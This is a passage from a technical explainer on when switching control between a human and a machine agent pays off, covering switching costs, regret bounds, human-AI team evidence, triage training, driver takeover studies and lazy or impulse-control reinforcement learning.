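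The learned manager saw only the position and not the two proposed moves, much like a switching policy that chooses a driver before the driver acts. To train it, Shoresh and Loewenstein played out the game twice from each disagreement, once after each player's move, and let the current manager make the later choices. The manager therefore learned how games went for this particular team. It achieved a little over a third of the oracle's gain over Maia. (The oracle is not a realistic rival, because it could simulate the opponent's replies.)

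The gains shrank in less equal teams. With a somewhat stronger Leela, the learned manager still beat Leela alone but did worse than the engine. In the two most unequal teams, neither manager beat Leela, but the oracle still beat it considerably. The weaker player could apparently still contribute some decisive moves, but the oracle used it sparingly, which suggests that these moves were few and hard to find.

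### How expensive a handover can be

In the example with clear and busy traffic, the driver doesn't affect the traffic, so the savings are the differences in immediate cost. The human alone has a cost of 1 per step. The machine alone has a cost of 0 in clear traffic and 4 in busy traffic, and traffic is busy half the time, so its long-run average is 2 per step.

If the machine drives in clear traffic and the human drives in busy traffic, the driving costs 0.5 per step on average. Traffic changes on one step in ten, and each change requires a handover, so the total cost is $0.5+0.1c_x$ per step. This is lower than the machine's cost of 2 when the switching cost $c_x$ is below 15, but lower than the human's cost of 1 only when $c_x$ is below 5. Above 5, the best long-run policy is to leave the human in control.

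The same limit follows from a single spell of clear traffic. A spell lasts ten steps on average, and the machine saves 1 per step, so an average spell saves 10 and requires two handovers, one to the machine and one back. A shorter spell saves less but still requires both handovers.

| Chance that traffic stays the same | Average spell, in steps | Cost per step with switching | Switching wins if $c_x$ is below |
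|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | $0.5+0.5c_x$ | 1 |
| 0.9 | 10 | $0.5+0.1c_x$ | 5 |
| 0.99 | 100 | $0.5+0.01c_x$ | 50 |

With the switching cost of 1.5 from the three-step example, the switching policy costs 0.65 per step when traffic persists with probability 0.9. If the drivers' skills stay the same but that probability falls to 0.5, the policy costs 1.25 per step, and the human should drive all the time.

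The machine's cost in busy traffic does not affect the limit, because the policy never uses the machine there. If that cost were 40 instead of 4, the machine's average cost when acting alone would be 20, but switching would still beat either agent alone up to a switching cost of 5. If the machine's cost in clear traffic were 0.8 instead of 0, however, it would save only 2 per clear spell, and the limit would fall to 1. The limit depends on how much better the weaker agent is in the situations that suit it, which averages over all situations do not show.

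### What the switcher cannot see

All this assumes the switcher always has the correct traffic level. Suppose instead that it always follows the latest reading from a sensor that is wrong on one step in ten, independently each time. The driving cost rises from 0.5 to 0.7 per step, mainly because the machine sometimes drives in busy traffic. The false readings also increase the share of steps with a handover from 10% to about 24%. Switching now beats the human alone only if a handover costs less than about 1.2. If the sensor is right less than 75% of the time, following it is worse than leaving the human in control, even if handovers cost nothing.

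A better switcher would wait for several matching readings before acting. It would avoid many of the false alarms but react later to real changes, so some of the loss would remain.

People often have information that a switcher lacks. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a doctor who has talked with the patient. Such information makes the human more valuable, but the switcher can account only for its average value. If the doctor knows something important about one patient in twenty, and nothing in the recorded state distinguishes that patient, the switcher has to treat all twenty alike.

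### When learning pays for itself

Let Δ be the expected saving per episode of the best switching policy, compared with the better agent alone. Over $K$ episodes, a switcher that knew this policy from the start would save $K\Delta$. A learner saves that amount minus its regret. If the regret is at most $B\sqrt K$, the learner is certainly ahead once

$$K\Delta>B\sqrt K,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad K>\left(\frac{B}{\Delta}\right)^2.$$

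In the first example of regret, with $B=20$ and $\Delta=2$, this took 100 episodes. With a gain of 1 per episode it takes 400, and with a gain of 0.2 it takes 10,000. Small gains are therefore less attractive both because they are worth less and because they take much longer to arrive.

Before that point, the learner can be behind the better agent, by at most $B^2/(4\Delta)$ under the bound. In the first case, this maximum is 50 and occurs after 25 episodes. Perfect switching would save the same amount over those episodes. On a plot of total regret, the learner has made up any deficit when its curve drops below the better agent's straight line.

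"Certainly" is too strong because regret bounds like the one for UCRL2-MC hold only with high probability, and their $B$ includes a slowly growing logarithm. The proven bound is also far too loose to use on the simulated road, so a designer would have to estimate $B$ from experiments.

The calculation also assumes that somebody knows which agent is better alone. If nobody does, the natural alternative to switching is to try each agent for a while and keep the better one. This requires only an estimate of each agent's average performance, whereas a switching policy requires knowing how both agents perform in many states. A fair test of learned switching would compare it with this simpler method.

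If the two agents have no complementary strengths, Δ is zero and the learner never makes up its losses from exploration. The same happens if the penalty for handovers outweighs the benefit of those strengths, or if the switcher lacks the information to tell when to use them. A more common obstacle is a short deployment. Someone who rents a car for a week may return it before the switcher has learned much about their driving, unless data from other drivers have already reduced $B$.

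Drift has a similar effect because it makes old data misleading. If the learner needs 10,000 episodes to make up for its early losses and the driver's habits change noticeably within 1,000, it may never catch up. Such changes are likely when people are new to a system. *Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems* (2023) cites a study by Erdogan and Argall in which users of a robotic wheelchair with shared control had fewer collisions and manoeuvred better in later sessions.

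The proven bound is also weaker for dangerous tasks, because $B$ is proportional to the largest cost that a single step can have. If a collision costs 1,000 instead of 10 and Δ stays the same, $B$ is about a hundred times as large, and it takes about 10,000 times as long before the bound guarantees a net benefit from switching. However, Δ may also grow if the purpose of switching is to avoid collisions.

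### Do human-machine teams beat their best member?

The broadest evidence from real people concerns AI assistance in general. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. Teams did better than people alone by a Hedges' g of 0.53, or roughly half a standard deviation. But in the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, teams did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.35. Excluding outlying experiments reduced this shortfall to 0.20.

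Their earlier meta-analysis, published in 2024 and mostly about older kinds of AI, found that teams fell short of their best member by 0.23. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that, in that analysis, teams beat their best member by 0.46 where the human was better than the AI, and fell short by 0.54 where the AI was better.

This is consistent with the guarantee that the best switching policy does at least as well as either agent, because the guarantee covers only an optimal rule and the teams in these experiments did not follow one. Always using the AI's answer would have matched the AI's performance, but people who can reject an answer will sometimes reject a correct one. They also sometimes accept a wrong one. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists' accuracy fell from roughly 80% to between 20% and 45% when a supposed AI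 gave them wrong suggestions. A driver who has control for a step gets no such suggestion, so switching avoids this error.

The closest thing to switching in the meta-analysis is a division of labour, in which the human and the AI handle different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues found that human-AI combinations performed better, relative to the better of the two alone, in experiments with some division of labour than in those without. This is encouraging, but they tested many features of the experiments without correcting for multiple comparisons, and the experiments with a division of labour may have differed in other ways.

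Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, worked out when a team beats both of its members on a single yes-or-no decision. Each member must correct the other's errors often enough to outweigh the correct answers that the team spoils. Suppose that in 100 cases both are right in 60, only the human in 10, only the AI in 20, and neither in 10. The human is then right 70% of the time and the AI 80%. If the team picks the right member in a share $r$ of each kind of disagreement, it gains $10r$ cases over the AI and loses $20(1-r)$, so it beats the AI only if $r$ is above two thirds.

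The test gets harder when the AI is more dominant. If only the human were right in 2 cases and only the AI in 28, the team would have to settle more than 93% of disagreements correctly. In seven clinical case studies, Campagner and colleagues found what they call a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI advantage makes people less likely to correct the AI's errors. They cite a proof by Peng and colleagues that a rule based only on the two members' overall accuracy generally cannot beat both. Such a rule cannot distinguish the 2 cases where only the human is right from the 28 where only the AI is.

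Useful signals of this kind can come from the AI. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) describes an experiment with AIs that were all right 66% of the time but differed in how well their stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. This was measured by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC 0.1 higher went with a gain of about 2 percentage points in the team's accuracy relative to its best member. People made the final decisions in this experiment, but a switcher choosing between the AI and a person would benefit from the same information.

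### Sequential tasks with real people

Very little of this evidence directly concerns switching control from step to step. No published experiment seems to have both used a learned policy to choose between a real person and a machine at every step and tested each of them alone on the same task. Balazadeh and colleagues name tests with real people as future work. The closest experiments differ in who decides which one acts, or in what they measure.

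*Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025) has a similar set-up. Participants played a form of chess in which one partner names the type of piece and the other chooses the move, and they picked their role each turn. The experiment studied people's preferences for these roles and did not test whether the team outperformed its best member.

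In *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019) found that operators did better when they could switch between manual control and autonomous navigation than when they had only one mode. They also tested a version in which either the operator or a program could initiate the switch, with the program responding to how well the robot was currently performing. In simulation, this improved navigation further and reduced the operators' workload, but on a physical robot the operator and the program sometimes competed for control. Experts designed the program's rule, so the experiment did not test whether such a rule could be learned.

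In *SAPS*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements. In one version, the user had full control whenever they moved the controls, and the model had control the rest of the time. Thirteen people tried to stack cups and take a pen out of a cup while watching through a webcam.

| Control of the real arm | Attempts that succeeded |
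|---|---|
| Model alone | 8.3% |
| Person alone | 34.5% |
| Person can take over from the model | 77.4% |

Someone who knew before every attempt whether the person or the model would succeed alone, and picked accordingly, could have succeeded in at most 34.5 + 8.3 = 42.8% of attempts. The rest of the improvement must therefore come from changing control during an attempt, which is the strongest evidence from real people for switching within a task.

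The size of the improvement probably depends on the time limit, though. Successful attempts by hand took 42 seconds on average and the limit was 50, so many attempts may have failed because people ran out of time. In a separate simulated test, an expert user's success rate by hand rose from 47% to 87% when the limit tripled. In the main study's simulated tasks, takeover succeeded in 65.5% of attempts and manual control in 44%, but this difference was not statistically significant.

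Experts also had less to gain from sharing control. On ten simulated tasks, manual control by an expert succeeded 98.8% of the time, and the three ways of sharing control that Zhou and colleagues tested succeeded 92.6% to 97.4% of the time. Successful attempts took 11 to 13 seconds with sharing and 46 seconds without it, so whether sharing beat the expert depends on how much a designer values time compared with success. An expert user with quadriplegia succeeded equally often on the real arm with and without sharing. He preferred manual control there and found it less work, so a control cost that penalises human driving would have the wrong sign for him.

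In all these trials, the person decided when to take over and could see when the model was about to fail. A learned switcher would have to detect those moments itself.

Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues ran the largest experiment, in which 1,600 people played a game about stopping a wildfire. At each step, the player chose one burning tile to extinguish. An AI rated the options, and the system hid those with low ratings. One setting controlled how many options remained, from only the top-rated one to all of them. These two extremes were practically the same as the AI acting alone and the human acting alone, so the best setting could hardly do worse than either. The best switching policy cannot do worse than either agent for the same reason.

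At the best setting, players did about 30% better than people without help and 2.31% better than the AI. This shows that a team can beat a machine much stronger than its human member in a sequential task, even though the human acted at every step and control never switched. The gain over the AI is small, and Straitouri and colleagues appear to have picked the best setting using the same games they used to measure its performance, which would somewhat overstate the gain.

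The 2.31% also excludes the games played to find the setting. Straitouri and colleagues judged their search algorithm by the quality of its final choice, and in the run they show in detail, it was allowed 30,000 games. Many of the settings it had to try were worse than leaving everything to the AI. In a game, trying them uses up only the players' time and the money paid to them. In a real fire, the later gains would first have to make up for the losses in those trials.

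## Training the machine for shared control and allowing for changes in the human

The theory so far treats both agents as fixed and covers only how to switch between them. A designer usually cannot change the human but can retrain the machine, and Balazadeh and colleagues suggest that optimising the agents and the switching policy together may work better. One reason is that the machine that drives best alone can do worse than another when it shares control with a human.

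Suppose a small machine can learn to handle either traffic or bad road surfaces, but not both, and that the two are equally common. Its cost per step is 0 in the situation it has learned. Otherwise it is 5 in traffic and 3 on bad surfaces. A machine that has to drive alone should learn traffic, for an average cost of 1.5 instead of 2.5. Now suppose a human can also drive, with a cost of 1 in traffic and 4 on bad surfaces. The machine that learned traffic is better than the human in both situations, so switching to the human never helps and the team's average cost stays at 1.5. The machine that learned bad surfaces can leave traffic to the human, which brings the team's average cost down to 0.5.

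Even a machine without such limits can work poorly with a human. Like the chess engine that managed Maia and Leela, a machine that learned to drive alone plans as if it will make every later move itself, so just before handing control to the human, it might enter a lane that only it can handle.

In *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021) studied the one-shot version of this problem. They worked out when models, including those trained for full automation, benefit from deferring to a human. They also proved that the best rule for a given model and share of cases to defer is again a threshold.

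Training the machine along with the switching rule is harder, because the best machine depends on which steps it will get, and which steps it should get depends on how well it handles them. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Algorithmic Triage*, Straitouri and colleagues jointly train the machine and the rule for choosing who acts in a sequence of decisions.

### The human and the machine as options

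Straitouri and colleagues call their rule a triage policy. Let $g(s)$ be the probability that it gives the machine control in state $s$. The expected cost of letting agent $d$ take the next step is then

$$Q(s,d)=c_c(d)+\sum_a p_d(a\mid s)\Big(c_e(s,a)+\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big),$$

where $V(s')=g(s')\,Q(s',M)+(1-g(s'))\,Q(s',H)$ is the expected cost from the next state onwards. The human's policy $p_H$ is fixed, and training can change only $g$ and the machine's policy $p_M$.

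This is a version of the options framework in reinforcement learning. An option is a behaviour, such as driving to the next junction, that a higher-level policy can select and that normally runs until it finishes. Here the two options are human driving and machine driving, and the triage policy can interrupt either at any step. Balazadeh and colleagues accept that agents fit the mathematics of options but consider the two conceptually different, because options usually represent subtasks that a designer can optimise, while each agent here can do the whole task and may be beyond the designer's control.

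The formula includes control costs but no switching cost, so the triage policy can change drivers at every step without penalty and does not take the previous driver as an input. A switching cost would require that input, as in the 2-layer MDP.

### Learning from records of the human alone

The first of the two training stages uses only records of the human driving alone, so an untrained machine never controls the car. It is an actor-critic method in which the critic estimates $Q(s,d)$ and training adjusts the actor, which is the machine's policy, to reduce the estimated cost. The triage policy usually picks the agent with the lower estimated $Q$, but with a small probability picks the other.

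The records show what happened after the human's choices, but the machine would choose differently. Straitouri and colleagues correct for this with importance ratios, $p_M(a\mid s)/p_H(a\mid s)$. If the human steers left 20% of the time in some state and the machine would do so 60% of the time, the ratio is 3, so every recorded left turn counts three times. If both go straight the rest of the time, the ratio for going straight is 40% to 80%, so those records count half.

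No ratio can make up for an action that the human never takes. The theory therefore assumes coverage: the human has some chance of taking every action the machine might take. The simulated human in the experiments does not satisfy this assumption. It moves to whichever of the next cells looks best, choosing at random only when there is a tie, and in two of the three scenarios it mistakes cars for empty road. In those scenarios, if the next cells are road, a car and a stone, it chooses at random between the road and the car, so the records include both outcomes. If they are a car, grass and a stone, it always drives at the car, so the records contain no evidence that grass would have been better.

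The records also contain the wrong mix of states, because a team would take the car to different places than the human alone. Emphatic weights correct for this. A state's weight should be the expected number of times the team would reach it with the machine in control, starting from the states in the human's records. The algorithm estimates these weights by keeping a running total over each recorded drive and multiplying it by the importance ratio wherever the machine would have acted. This can make the estimates very noisy, because five steps in a row with a ratio of 3 multiply a weight by 243.

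The printed theorem has an error in these weights. If the machine drives in one state and the human always drives in the next, changing what the machine would do in the second state has no effect on the team, so the weight there should be zero. The derivation in the paper's appendix gives zero, but the theorem multiplies two matrices in the wrong order and gives a positive weight. The pseudocode follows the theorem, so as written, the first stage also trains the machine for states in which the human would be driving. This does little harm to a large network, but a small one could waste capacity on skills the team does not need, which joint training should prevent.

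### Training with both agents in the car

In the second stage, the human and the machine drive together under the triage policy, and both the critic and the machine keep learning. The machine updates its policy only after steps in which it drove. Straitouri and colleagues include this stage because switching may change how the human drives, and records of the human driving alone cannot show that change.

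The theorem for this stage also has a slip. It adjusts the probability of an action according to the value of the current state, which is the same for every action, so the adjustments would average out to zero. In their experiments, Straitouri and colleagues instead used the cost of the action plus the change in expected future cost, a standard choice that does distinguish good actions from bad ones.

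The proofs also cover only part of the method. They give the direction in which to adjust the machine's policy when the critic is exact and the human's policy is known. They also show that this direction stays the same when the triage policy depends on the machine, because a tiny change in the machine does not change which agent is better in any state, except at exact ties. The critic provably converges if it is a linear function and the triage policy is fixed. In the experiments, the critic was a neural network and the triage policy changed throughout training, so Straitouri and colleagues could only observe that it worked well. They say a convergence proof for the complete method could be a "breakthrough result". Unlike UCRL2-MC, the method has no regret bound.

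### Three scenarios with blind spots

The experiments use the simulated three-lane road, but the agents see further ahead. The state contains the types of the current cell and of all cells in the next six rows, which allows about 275 billion combinations. UCRL2-MC could not keep counts for that many states, so neural networks are needed in practice. The environment cost is the cost of the cell the car moves into, and each episode lasts 20 steps.

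| Scenario | Human mistakes for road | Machine cannot recognise | Cost per step of human control | Cost per step of machine control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Cars | Grass | 0 | 0 |
| II | Cars | Nothing | 0 | 1 |
| III | Grass, and cars at the moment of a switch | Stones | 1 | 0 |

Scenario II represents a human who wants to stay in charge, and scenario III a human who is briefly inattentive when control changes. All methods were trained on 60,000 offline episodes, followed by 100,000 online episodes in scenarios I and II and 200,000 in scenario III. At one second per step, a person would need 333 hours to produce the offline records. The online stage would take another 556 hours, or 1,111 in scenario III, with the person and the machine sharing control.

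Straitouri and colleagues compared average costs on 1,000 random test episodes. In scenarios I and II, the jointly trained team had a lower average cost than the human alone or a machine trained to drive alone. The machine had control for about 45% of the steps in scenario I and about 25% in scenario II, where using the machine added a cost. The 25% is plausible for a policy that calls the machine mainly when a car is directly ahead. In light traffic, where every episode starts, at least one of three cells contains a car 27% of the time.

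A harder test compares the jointly trained team with one whose machine learned to drive alone and then stayed fixed while the triage policy kept learning. In scenarios I and II, this second team did about as well as the first, probably because the programmers built in the machine's blind spot and let it learn everything else, so it never had to give up one skill for another. These scenarios show that switching helps when the agents have complementary strengths, but they barely test whether training a machine alone makes it a worse partner.

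Joint training had an advantage only in scenario III, where the human became inattentive when control switched. In one example, the fixed machine could not recognise a stone ahead, so the triage policy handed over to the human, who then failed to notice a car. The jointly trained team left the machine in control. This result supports the second training stage, but the fixed machine stopped learning after the offline stage, while the jointly trained one could learn for 200,000 more episodes. A machine that had trained alone for as long would have been a fairer baseline. Each method also ran only once per scenario, so we don't know how much the results vary by chance.

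Neither team's triage policy took the previous driver as an input, although the human's attention depended on who had driven last. The critic could therefore learn only one average cost for human driving in each state, mixing steps just after a handover with steps on which the human was already driving. A policy with this input could leave an attentive human in control near a car but avoid handing control to the human there.

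### Letting behaviour depend on who drove last

The 2022 theory can include this information. Balazadeh and colleagues note that their results still hold if an agent's action probabilities also depend on the previous agent, as in $p_{d_t}(a_t\mid s_t,d_{t-1})$, provided that the algorithm keeps separate confidence sets for each case. The human then has one policy for the first step after taking over from the machine and another for steps when the human was already in control.

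Planning becomes no harder, because the state already includes the previous driver. But that driver now affects both the switching cost and how the next driver steers, so the lowest achievable costs for two previous drivers can differ by more than the switching cost.

The extra estimation seems to add little to the regret bound. On the simulated road with 1,875 states, the number of action distributions rises from 3,750 to 7,500, so the agents' term grows by a factor of $\sqrt2$, or about 41%. The environment's term stays the same because the road's transitions depend on the steering, not on the driver's history. For a single team, the environment's term is about 30 times larger than the agents' term, so the total bound rises by little more than 1%. The agents' term matters more when many teams share road data.

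However, the data for the new distributions would arrive slowly. UCRL2-MC needs 39 observations before it can rule anything out, which would take 780 visits to a state if only one in 20 involved a handover to the human. Switching costs would make handovers even rarer. Optimism makes them more frequent, but only by having the algorithm hand over repeatedly in the same dangerous situation.

### Slow recovery and fatigue need more memory

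A policy that depends only on the previous driver has no information about the handover after one step. If the human needs ten steps to recover and the state includes the number of steps since the handover, the number of action distributions for the human grows from 1,875 to 18,750. Adding ten levels of fatigue raises it to 187,500. Collecting 39 observations for each distribution would take more than 2,000 hours of human driving at one second per step, even if the observations were spread evenly.

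A designer can avoid most of this by specifying how fatigue works. In their model of referrals to a tiring expert, Zhang and colleagues add one to the workload whenever the human handles a case and leave it unchanged when the AI does. The simulated human's accuracy rises during a warm-up and then declines along an S-shaped curve. In one example, it starts at 80%, peaks at 95% and falls towards 50%. Because every referral moves the human along this curve, the system can save the human for harder cases later.

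The model leaves out recovery within a session, which is reasonable for a radiologist with a continuous queue but less so for a driver who rests while the machine drives. If workload could only rise, ten minutes of driving after an hour's rest would count the same as ten minutes after an hour at the wheel. For a driver, workload would have to fall during machine control, and the designer would need to know how fast.

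If the form of the decline is unknown, a system can try to infer it from recent performance. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) uses a recurrent neural network, which carries forward a summary of earlier cases and takes the expert's most recently observed success or failure as an input. The paper cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose rate of correctly clearing healthy patients fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. The method beat standard deferral in experiments with simulated experts, some of which used accuracy curves from real image annotators.

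If Mou and colleagues' method were applied to driving, its weak point would be missing feedback. Their system gets feedback on the expert's accuracy only when it refers a case, and otherwise keeps the last result. A switcher that left the machine in control for half an hour would likewise have only half-hour-old information about the human's driving. The method also tracks the expert's current reliability without planning for how current referrals will affect it later.

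### How real drivers take over

Experiments with drivers show that these models would have to represent wide variation in how long people take to resume control. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on takeovers from automated cars. It defines takeover time as the time from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. It cites an analysis of 520 cases in which study averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. Within studies, the distribution typically has a long tail of slow drivers, so a system built around the mean would leave many people too little time.

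Liang and colleagues found 23 factors that affect takeover time, including the driver's other activities, and concluded that no fixed allowance suits every case. Too short an allowance is dangerous, but drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm. They calculated an average allowance of 6 seconds from the recommendations of earlier studies, on top of a takeover time of 2.65 seconds. Together these would take almost nine steps of a ten-step episode, whereas the basic switching model changes drivers instantly.

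Drivers who take over quickly do not necessarily take over well. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) cites studies in which drivers who were more aware of their surroundings did not always take over faster or better. Mental load seemed to affect takeover quality more than awareness did. A switcher that learned only how quickly a driver responds could therefore misjudge how well that person will drive.

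The effects also last well beyond the first response. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus, 2024) analysed 704 takeovers by 58 people in a driving simulator. Drivers' eyes settled on the road after about 2 seconds, but their steering took about 8 seconds to steady and their speed took 8 to 10. The paper also cites an experiment in which about a quarter of drivers had trouble staying in their lane for more than five minutes.

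Recovery also differs between people. In *Evolution mechanism and progressive reshaping model of driving behaviors*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 15 drivers in simulated emergency takeovers. The drivers barely steered during the first second and overcorrected between about 2 and 6 seconds. By a measure based on arm muscle activity, skilled drivers regained normal control after 5.8 to 7.2 seconds and novices after 9.3 to 10.8. The sample is small, but the times are of the same order of magnitude as those of Gruden and colleagues. The one step of inattention in scenario III is much shorter than either group's recovery.

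Data from real roads are harder to interpret. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of cars that steer and control speed under the driver's supervision. They looked at time to collision, the distance to the car ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. In 2,031 cases the gap was closing when the system disengaged, and in 78.5% of these the lowest time to collision was smaller in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. The conflict took a median of 2.1 seconds to ease.

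This does not show that the handover made driving worse. Drivers often take over because a conflict is already developing, and a car keeps closing in until the brakes take effect. Measuring the harm from the handover itself would require knowing what would have happened if an alert human had already been driving, or if the system had stayed in control. The drivers were also supposed to be watching the road, and 65.6% of those who braked or steered had begun before the system disengaged. Someone who looks up from a phone after a request to take over may do considerably worse.

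### One switching cost for every handover

The measurements suggest that the effects of these handovers persist and are more harmful in some situations than in others, so a fixed switching cost probably doesn't describe them fairly. The error can be large where planning ahead matters most.

Suppose that having the human drive through a stretch of dense traffic saves 6 units, not counting the handover. A handover in the traffic does 5 units of harm, so the net saving is 1. A handover on the clear road two steps earlier does 0.5 units of harm, and the extra human driving reduces the saving by another 0.4, which leaves 5.1. Suppose also that nine in ten handovers happen on clear roads and the designer uses the average harm, 0.95, as a fixed switching cost. The early handover then seems to save 4.65 and the late one 5.05, so the switcher waits until the traffic to hand over and actually saves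 1.

A state-dependent switching cost would fix this example, and backward induction could handle it easily. But UCRL2-MC takes costs as given, so the designer would have to set one for every situation and driver. If the state instead records the time since the takeover, the algorithm can learn from data how clumsy each driver is, and the environment cost includes the resulting collisions and near misses.

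The designer would then have to lower the switching cost to avoid counting the same harm twice. The remaining cost would be the strain on the driver, which can outlast the clumsiness. In Gruden and colleagues' data, drivers' skin conductance, a sign of stress, was still unsettled after their steering and speed had settled.

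## Other rules for passing control and pricing it

A designer can penalise human steps, handovers, or interventions by a supervising program. The three ten-step schedules below show how these penalties favour different behaviour. M stands for a machine step and H for a human step. The supervising program intervenes by choosing a driver again when the car breaks a safety limit, such as a minimum distance to the car ahead.

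| Schedule | Human steps | Handovers | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| M M M H H H H M M M | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| M H M H M H M H M M | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| M M M M M M M M M M | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The first two schedules cost the same under a charge per human step, but the alternating one costs four times as much as the other under a charge per handover. Leaving the machine in control throughout costs the least under either charge. A charge per intervention favours the single block of human driving, because the machine breaks the safety limit five times when it drives alone.

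The cost function with $c_x$ includes charges for steps and for handovers. Other researchers have dropped one of these or replaced both.

### Paying to take over from a default

*Lazy-MDPs* (Jacq, Ferret and colleagues, 2022) adds a "lazy" action to an ordinary MDP. Taking this action leaves the current step to a default policy, which can be a person, a simple program or random choice. The learning agent receives a penalty η whenever it picks any other action. One motivating example is a car that lets the human drive except in critical situations.

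In the 2-layer model's terms, η is a control cost for the learning agent, the default has no control cost, and handovers have no cost. Unlike a switching policy, the agent also learns how to act.

Jacq and colleagues maximise rewards over a task with no fixed end. Each later step counts a little less than the one before, by a discount factor γ just below 1. The value of a policy is then its ordinary value $V$ plus a negative term $C$ for the penalties:

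$$V_+(s)=V(s)+C(s),\qquad C(s)=-\eta\,\Pr(\text{agent acts in }s)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[C(s')\big].$$

For an agent that acts at every step, $C$ is −η/(1 − γ). With η = 0.02 and γ = 0.99, its total penalty is 2.

To decide whether acting is worth the penalty, let $Q(s,a)$ be the value of choosing action $a$ in state $s$, after subtracting this penalty and all later ones. If the agent acts, it gets the highest $Q$. If it leaves the step to the default, it gets the average of $Q$ over the default's choices, plus η, because it pays no penalty this time. The best policy therefore acts exactly when

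$$G(s)=\max_a Q(s,a)-\sum_a\bar\pi(a\mid s)\,Q(s,a)\;>\;\eta,$$

where $\bar\pi$ is the default policy. Jacq and colleagues call $G$ the lazy-gap. Suppose that steering left, straight and right have values of −2, −5 and −11. A default that picks each a third of the time gets −6 on average, so the gap is 4 and the agent acts if η is below 4. With the same values, a default that steers left nine times in ten and straight otherwise gets −2.3. The gap is then only 0.3.

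The penalty is useful only between two limits. If it is at or above the largest lazy-gap that occurs when the default makes all later decisions, the agent never acts. The designer can estimate this upper limit in advance because the default policy is available from the start. Below the lower limit, the agent always acts. The formula for the lower limit accounts for the fact that a lazy step can make the task last longer. If leaving one step to the default adds half a step to the task on average, and the agent would incur the penalty on every later step, it saves only half a penalty. The penalty must then be twice as high to make the lazy step worthwhile than if the task length stayed the same.

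In a small test called Rivers and Bridges, the agent must cross three rivers by slippery bridges, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −100 for falling in. Jacq and colleagues made the default policy optimal everywhere except on the bridges, where it moves at random. The best policy correctly takes control only on the bridges, but the test was set up to make that the right answer.

Their main experiment, which is more informative, used six Atari games in which good strategies are hard to discover, and a default that chose actions at random. It compared their method with DQN, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that chooses every action itself.

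| Game | Steps on which the agent acted | Score relative to DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Gravitar | under 10% | almost 100% |
| Private Eye | 20% | over 100% |
| Zaxxon | under 30% | 80% |

In Frostbite, the agent with a low penalty scored twice as high as DQN. The scores are averages of only three runs per setting and don't include the penalties.

An agent can do better by acting less when the default policy is random, because random moves help it explore. Jacq and colleagues tested this in a maze with a treasure behind a locked door and a small reward close to the start. With no penalty for taking control, the agent settled for the small reward. With a penalty of 0.03, it kept moving at random long enough to find the key and the treasure, and with 0.05 it never took control. A human default would not explore like this, so the gains in score are weak evidence about driving. The list of states in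 which the agent takes over could be more useful there, because an expert could check whether the driver needs help in those situations.

An agent that has control for only a small share of the time can still cause many handovers. In Ms Pacman, the agent sometimes took control for a single frame and then gave it back. This is harmless when the default is a random number generator, but a driver would find it very disruptive.

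When the human is the default in the example with clear and busy traffic, the machine takes over in clear traffic whenever η is below 1, because it saves 1 per step there. It does so even if the clear spells are too short for the savings to outweigh the handovers. Because η is a penalty per step, raising it above 1 to prevent these switches would also stop the machine from taking over in clear spells of a hundred steps, where switching is worthwhile.

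### When the alternative is to do nothing

In some tasks, nobody needs to be in control all the time. An investor who pays a fee for each trade can wait between trades, and a spacecraft can coast. *Timing is Everything* (Mguni, Sootla and colleagues, 2022) introduces LICRA, the "Learnable Impulse Control Reinforcement Algorithm", for such problems. Impulse control is the branch of control theory in which a controller intervenes in separate bursts.

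LICRA trains two policies together. One proposes an action and the other decides whether to carry it out. If $R$ is the reward, $c(s,a)$ the cost of acting and 0 the action of doing nothing, the best achievable value satisfies

$$v(s)=\max\Big\{\max_{a\ne 0}\big[R(s,a)-c(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')\mid s,a]\big],\;\;R(s,0)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')\mid s,0]\Big\}.$$

The agent should act when acting, after its cost, is at least as good as doing nothing. This is close to the lazy-gap rule, with inaction as the default and a cost that can vary with the state and the action. Unlike a switching policy, LICRA can propose an action before deciding whether to take it, because both of its policies belong to the same program.

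The cost of an action always includes a fixed part, which favours a few large actions over many small ones. In one of Mguni and colleagues' tests, an agent must cross a six-by-six grid from one corner to the opposite one. Any move costs 1, whatever its length, and wind near the start pushes the agent diagonally towards the goal. The best plan is to wait two steps and then cover the remaining distance in a single jump.

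The fixed cost applies every time a controller acts, so a controller that acts on ten steps in a row incurs it ten times. Despite its name, it is therefore not a switching cost. Applying it at each step is right for brokers' fees but not for handovers.

Mguni and colleagues compared LICRA with the same learning algorithm, PPO, without the separate decision on whether to act:

| Task | Cost of acting | Average reward, PPO | Average reward, LICRA with PPO |
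|---|---|---|---|
| Moving money between two assets | 1 per trade | 19.60 | 26.40 |
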